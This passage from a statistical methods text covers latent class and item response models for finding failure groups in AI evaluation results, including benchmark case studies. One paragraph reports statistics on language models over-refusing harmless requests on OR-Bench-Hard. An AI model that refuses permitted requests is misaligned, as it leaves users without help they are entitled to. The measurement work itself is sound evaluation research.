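Then for every finite number $k$,

$$P(K=k\mid x_1,\dots,x_n)\to 0\quad\text{as } n\to\infty$$

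As the data grow, the posterior concentrates on mixtures closer and closer to $f_0$. But for any fixed $k$, mixtures with at most $k$ components can't come arbitrarily close to $f_0$. If they could, the last three conditions would guarantee a limit that also had at most $k$ components and equalled $f_0$, which contradicts the starting assumption. The posterior probability of having at most $k$ components therefore goes to zero for every $k$.

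Cai and colleagues saw the effect in samples of ordinary size. They fitted mixtures of normal distributions to between 50 and 10,000 simulated values. The posterior settled on the right number when the values came from one or two normal distributions, but the estimated number kept rising when they came from Laplace distributions, which have sharper peaks and heavier tails. Drawing 1% of the values from a Laplace distribution was enough to cause this. In gene activity data from mouse brain cells, the estimate matched the known number of cell types with 100 cells, then exceeded it as the sample grew towards 3,008.

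Setting a maximum number of components doesn't solve the problem, because under similar conditions the posterior concentrates on the maximum. With a prior that allowed one to six components, the posterior moved to six for the Laplace data.

### What carries over to pass/fail tables

The theorem doesn't apply directly to a latent class model for yes-or-no checks. With $J$ checks, some mixture of $2^{J-1}$ classes always matches the table of response patterns exactly, because each pattern of the first $J-1$ checks can have its own class, with the last check varying within it. The third condition fails too, because different sets of classes can give identical predictions, as with three classes and four checks.

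The number of classes can grow only until the model reproduces the table. Eight classes are always enough to do that for four checks. For 20 checks, the number guaranteed to be enough is 524,288, which is too large to be a practical limit.

When one grader's errors affect more than one check, BIC can select a class that isn't real, and collecting more data makes this more likely. Suppose four checks each fail on 10% of prompts and there are no groups. One grader marks both check 1 and check 4, and its errors make them fail together on 3% of prompts instead of the 1% expected from unrelated checks. A two-class model can match this perfectly with a class that holds 5% of the prompts and in which checks 1 and 4 each fail about 72% of the time. BIC selects one class for 500 prompts but two from about 1,000. If the two checks failed together on only 1.5% of prompts, the false class would appear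 at about 18,000 prompts.

A tester who suspects this can combine checks 1 and 4 into one indicator with four outcomes. The model then no longer assumes that the two checks are independent, and three indicators are still enough to identify two classes.

### Whether the problem is manageable

*Bayesian nonparametric mixture inconsistency for the number of components* (Chaumeny, van der Molen Moris and colleagues, 2022) examined how much these results matter in practice, using simulations and gene data to study both Dirichlet process mixtures and models with a prior on $K$. When the components were correctly specified, the Dirichlet process mixtures overestimated the number of clusters only slightly, and a good representative grouping might correct this. When the components were misspecified, both kinds of model could overestimate the number considerably, but the groups were often still interpretable.

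This reply is consistent with the theorem. Clusters can be useful even when their number is wrong, since a real group may still be recognizable if the model splits it in two or adds small groups around it. Cai and colleagues accept that the posterior may still be informative for a finite sample if the analyst accounts for how it depends on the amount of data. Other statisticians have proposed merging tiny clusters after sampling or using methods that tolerate small errors in the model. Chaumeny and colleagues note that one merging method requires a mathematical rate specific to each kind of mixture, which its creators supply for normal components.

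Refitting the model to random subsets of, say, 500, 1,000, 2,000 and 4,000 prompts helps show which failure groups are credible. A group that appears at 1,000 prompts and keeps the same profile at 4,000 is more credible than the total number of classes, which may well have risen as the subsets grew.

### Classes created by a continuous trait

The psychologists Daniel Bauer and Patrick Curran used simulated data in 2003 to show that growth mixture models can find several classes in data from a single population. The models assumed that the values in each class were normally distributed. When the population's distribution was skewed, two normal classes fitted better than one.

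Pass/fail data have the same problem. Suppose each prompt has its own failure probability, the same for every check, and these probabilities are spread evenly from 0% to 40%. The prompts differ only in degree. Yet a latent class model can reproduce the results exactly, even with unlimited data:

| Number of checks | Classes that fit perfectly | Class weights | Failure rate on every check |
|---|---|---|---|
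| 3 | 2 | 0.50, 0.50 | 8%, 32% |
| 5 | 3 | 0.28, 0.44, 0.28 | 5%, 20%, 35% |
| 7 | 4 | 0.17, 0.33, 0.33, 0.17 | 3%, 13%, 27%, 37% |

These values come from Gaussian quadrature, which replaces an average over a continuous range with a weighted average over a few points. In general, $K$ classes can reproduce the results of $2K-1$ such checks. No test of fit could reject the two classes in the first row. Adding checks would only reveal more "classes" along the same scale.

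### Profiles that rise together and profiles that cross

Item response models describe a continuous scale directly. In the two-parameter version, a unit at position $\theta$ on a scale of severity fails check $j$ with probability

$$P(\text{fail } j\mid\theta)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a_j(\theta-b_j)}}$$

where $b_j$ is the position at which failure becomes more likely than not and $a_j$ is how sharply the probability changes there. If every $a_j$ is positive, a unit further up the scale is more likely to fail every check. Classes that are just different points on the scale will then have profiles that rise together, as in all three rows of the quadrature table and most of the depression classes.

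Profiles cross when one class fails check 1 more often and the other fails check 2 more often. One scale of severity can't produce that. Crossing also leaves a trace in the raw results. In a two-class model, the excess rate at which checks $j$ and $l$ fail together is

$$c_{jl}=w(1-w)(\theta_{j1}-\theta_{j2})(\theta_{l1}-\theta_{l2})$$

where $\theta_{jk}$ is again the failure probability of check $j$ in class $k$. In the four-check example, the gaps on checks 1 and 2 are 0.55 and 0.45 in the same direction, so the excess is positive, at 0.022. If two equally large classes had gaps of the same size in opposite directions, the excess would be −0.062, and a failure on one check would make a failure on the other less likely.

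*Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from Web of Lies, a set of 250 yes-or-no logic puzzles.

| Language model | Correct when the answer is "Yes" (122 puzzles) | Correct when the answer is "No" (128 puzzles) |
|---|---|---|
| BgGPT | 122 | 0 |
| Hebrew-Gemma | 0 | 128 |
| calme | 111 | 118 |

BgGPT and Hebrew-Gemma have almost the same total score but opposite profiles. The simplest explanation is that BgGPT always answered "Yes" and Hebrew-Gemma always answered "No", although the records show only whether each answer was correct. A scale from weak to strong would put them side by side and hide the difference.

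Crossing profiles still don't prove that separate classes exist. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* found that language models with high scores on HarmBench, a test of refusing harmful requests, tend to have low scores on OR-Bench-Hard, which penalises refusing harmless ones. Correlations between scores on OR-Bench-Hard and scores on two tests of harmful requests were between −0.67 and −0.77. A strict class and a lenient class would have crossing profiles on these tests, but so would models spread smoothly along one scale of strictness. Crossing profiles suggest different kinds of failure, but a model's tendency towards each kind can be a matter of degree.

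### Continuous models of AI results

The same safety study estimated each language model's ability on eight benchmarks and looked for a few underlying scales, or factors, that could explain the correlations among these estimates. It used 134 models with complete results. One factor explained 47% of the variance in abilities, two explained 69%, and three 77%. The researchers called the three factors refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm.

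Continuous models avoid sorting units into kinds, but the number of factors can still be uncertain. In this study, a standard index of fit was 0.88 with two factors, below the usual threshold of 0.95, and 0.97 with three. The researchers also compared the factors with those in 1,000 random datasets without any structure. The third factor was stronger than its random counterpart and the fourth was not, which supported three factors, but another version of the comparison supported only two. The researchers conclude that they can't clearly decide between two and three.

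Luo and colleagues used a different continuous model for 1,348 language models and 5,761 items from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks that includes Web of Lies. It places language models and items on one map:

$$\log\frac{p_{mi}}{1-p_{mi}}=\theta_m+\beta_i-\lVert z_m-w_i\rVert$$

Here $p_{mi}$ is the probability that language model $m$ answers item $i$ correctly, $\theta_m$ is the model's overall performance and $\beta_i$ is the item's easiness. The last term is the distance between the model and the item on the map, so a model does relatively well on nearby items. Items on which the same models do unexpectedly badly end up close together, whether the items form tight groups or a continuous spread.

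On this map, "Yes" and "No" items from the same task often occupied separate areas. Luo and colleagues measured the separation by looking at each item's ten nearest neighbours from its task. If $O$ is the share of neighbours with the same correct answer and $N$ is the average share after shuffling the answer labels within tasks, the score is

$$A=\frac{O-N}{1-N}$$

A score of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement. The score for yes-or-no items was 0.96, but it fell to 0.11 when the researchers accounted for each language model's tendency to do better on particular answers in each task. So some of the apparent groups of items reflected which answer was correct, which a tester could easily mistake for a type of reasoning.

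The map also predicted withheld results slightly better than a model with only the overall, task and answer effects. In a sample of 100 language models, it gave each withheld result a probability about 2% higher on average, and the gain occurred in all ten repetitions. Both models were continuous, so the comparison doesn't show whether latent classes would have predicted better or worse.

### Models with both classes and a scale

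Mixture item response models let units belong to hidden classes and also vary along a scale within each class. Wallin and Huang recommend comparing three of them:

| Model | What differs between units |
|---|---|
| One class | Position on one scale with a normal distribution |
| Classes with the same indicators | Position on the scale, with a different distribution in each class |
| Classes with different indicators | Position on the scale and, at the same position, the chance of failing particular indicators |

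An improvement from the first model to the second isn't evidence of separate kinds. If $f_g(\theta)$ is the distribution of positions in class $g$, the second model gives exactly the same predictions as one class with the distribution

$$\bar f(\theta)=\sum_g w_g f_g(\theta)$$

The classes may simply reflect a skewed or lumpy distribution along a continuous scale. *Multidimensional Item Response Theory under General Latent Distributions* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) models such a distribution without classes, using a neural network to transform a normal distribution into one that can be skewed, heavy-tailed or have several peaks. In simulations where the true distribution was not normal, this method recovered the true values better than assuming a normal one. A tester can use a flexible model of this kind as the baseline that a latent class model has to beat.

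An improvement from the second model to the third is more interesting, because units with the same overall severity then fail different checks. But these classes may reflect a second scale that the analyst left out, or indicators that depend on one another. The comparison also needs some indicators that work the same way in every class. Without them, the model can't distinguish a class that fails more often in general from one that fails particular checks more often.

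### Dependence in leaderboards and agent tasks

Real evaluation data often violate the assumption of independence. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of explaining the relationships between items on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking with results for over 4,000 language models on six benchmarks. Some pairs of items remained related even under the best-fitting explanations. The most flexible explanations still fitted well when the researchers assigned items to benchmarks at random, so a good fit was weak evidence that the benchmark names described real divisions.

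Hardy and colleagues also point out that many entries are modified versions of a few base models. When the models are the units, these entries violate another assumption of latent class models, that the units are independent. Near-identical prompts cause the same problem. A class could then be just a family of related models or rewordings of one prompt.

Checks within one agent task can also fail together. *CLASHarness* calculated how many tasks each model would pass if its checks failed independently. It also calculated a co-failure lift, which compares the chance of a second check failing after one has failed with the chance expected if checks were independent.

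| Model | Checks passed | Tasks passed | Tasks passed if checks were independent | Lift, short tasks | Lift, long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 66.7% | 28.7% | 13.8% | 1.42 | 1.01 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.0% | 25.2% | 10.8% | 2.10 | 1.04 |
| Kimi K3 | 55.8% | 21.8% | 6.5% | 2.26 | 1.06 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 48.8% | 12.0% | 3.8% | 1.38 | 1.01 |

On short tasks, the lift was reliably above 1 for 11 of the 15 models tested. A latent class model fitted to those tasks would probably find a class that fails nearly everything. That class might include tasks on which agents made unrelated early mistakes that each spoiled the later steps. On long tasks, the lift was between 0.99 and 1.06, so there was little dependence for classes to explain.

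*WorkWorlds* (2026), a test of AI agents in an invented company, groups its scored criteria by task to account for dependence, because the criteria in a task share one request and one environment. It also repeats the analysis eight times, leaving out a different one of its eight tasks each time. A tester looking for failure groups could leave out one prompt template at a time in the same way, and if a class disappears, treat it as a feature of the missing template.

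### Refitting on data without classes

BIC and the bootstrap test compare one number of classes with another. To test whether classes are needed at all, the tester can simulate results from a model with no classes and see whether the same procedure still finds some:

1. Fit a continuous model, such as an item response model with a flexible distribution, to the real results.
2. Simulate at least 100 tables from it with the same numbers of prompts and checks, and the same missing cells.
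3. Run the entire search on each table, including the choice of the number of classes.
4. Compare the real groups with the simulated ones on their profiles, how well they separate and how well they predict new results.

FailureScope's permutation test skipped step 1 by shuffling the results instead of simulating a range of difficulty, and it skipped step 3 by keeping the original groups. If two checks share a grader, the simulation should include that dependence too.

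The opposite test is to plant a group in the data, as in the Domino paper, and count how often the search recovers it. If the search recovers a planted group of 20 prompts in only 15 of 100 attempts, failing to find such a group in the real data is weak evidence that none exists.

### New prompts and withheld outcomes

Repeating the analysis on new prompts helps guard against groups that appear only by chance in one sample, as fitting separate models to different trials did for respiratory disease. Picking whatever looks best in one sample overstates how good it is. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* fitted its model to half of the language models and picked the 25 AdvBench items that separated them most sharply. In the other half, those items kept only 28% of their estimated sharpness. Adding priors that restrained extreme estimates raised this to 68%.

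Another test is to predict withheld outcomes. In the four-check example, a tester could fit the classes without check 4 and then predict its results. Prompts that fail the other three checks should fail check 4 about 40% of the time, compared with 10% for prompts that pass all three. But a severity scale would predict a similar difference, so this kind of test supports the classes only if they predict withheld results better than the best continuous model does, or predict something a general scale can't, such as which fix will help which prompts.

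### Why a 1% group is hard to establish

If the failure-prone class in the four-check example made up 1% of prompts instead of 10%, with the same profile, a random sample of 1,000 prompts would contain about ten members of the class. The number would usually fall between 4 and 17. Only about four of the ten would fail three or more checks, and one or two ordinary prompts would also do so by chance.

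If the checks failed independently at the same overall rates, the tester would expect about two prompts with three or more failures. With the rare group, the expected number is about five. Those three extra prompts are most of the evidence for the group, and independent checks would produce five or more such prompts about 3% of the time. The table shows the BIC result, again assuming that the data match the example exactly.

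| Share of prompts in the group | Prompts | Members | Improvement from a second class | Charge for five parameters | Classes selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 15.1 | 23.0 | 1 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 100 | 151.3 | 34.5 | 2 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 10 | 8.6 | 34.5 | 1 |
| 1% | 5,000 | 50 | 42.9 | 42.6 | 2, barely |
| 1% | 10,000 | 100 | 85.8 | 46.1 | 2 |

BIC may be too strict here, since the tester learns the rare class's four failure rates from ten prompts, not 1,000. But even using log 10 for each of those four rates would give a total penalty of 16.1, nearly twice the improvement. A bootstrap test requires a smaller improvement, although with so little evidence its result would vary from sample to sample.

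Duplicate prompts can make the evidence for two classes look stronger than it is. If the tester copied each of the 1,000 prompts five times, and the copies had the same results, the improvement would rise to 42.9 and BIC would select two classes, even though the copies add no new information. Five close rewordings of each prompt could have nearly the same effect.

Even if the tester could identify all ten members of the group, its profile would be imprecise. If six of the ten failed check 1, the 95% interval for the group's failure rate on that check would run from 26% to 88%.

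Adding checks can help more than adding prompts. Suppose the tester had 20 checks that were independent within each class, and that the rare group failed each check 60% of the time while ordinary prompts failed each 5% of the time. With 1,000 prompts, a second class would then improve the fit by more than 330, compared with a penalty of 145 for its 21 parameters. But it is difficult to find 20 checks that really are independent within classes, and any dependence among them could create false classes.

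Another option, which needs fewer prompts, is to write new ones that match the group's description. If the description is right, about 24 of 40 such prompts should fail check 1, compared with about 2 of 40 ordinary prompts. A random sample would need about 4,000 prompts to include 40 members of the group.
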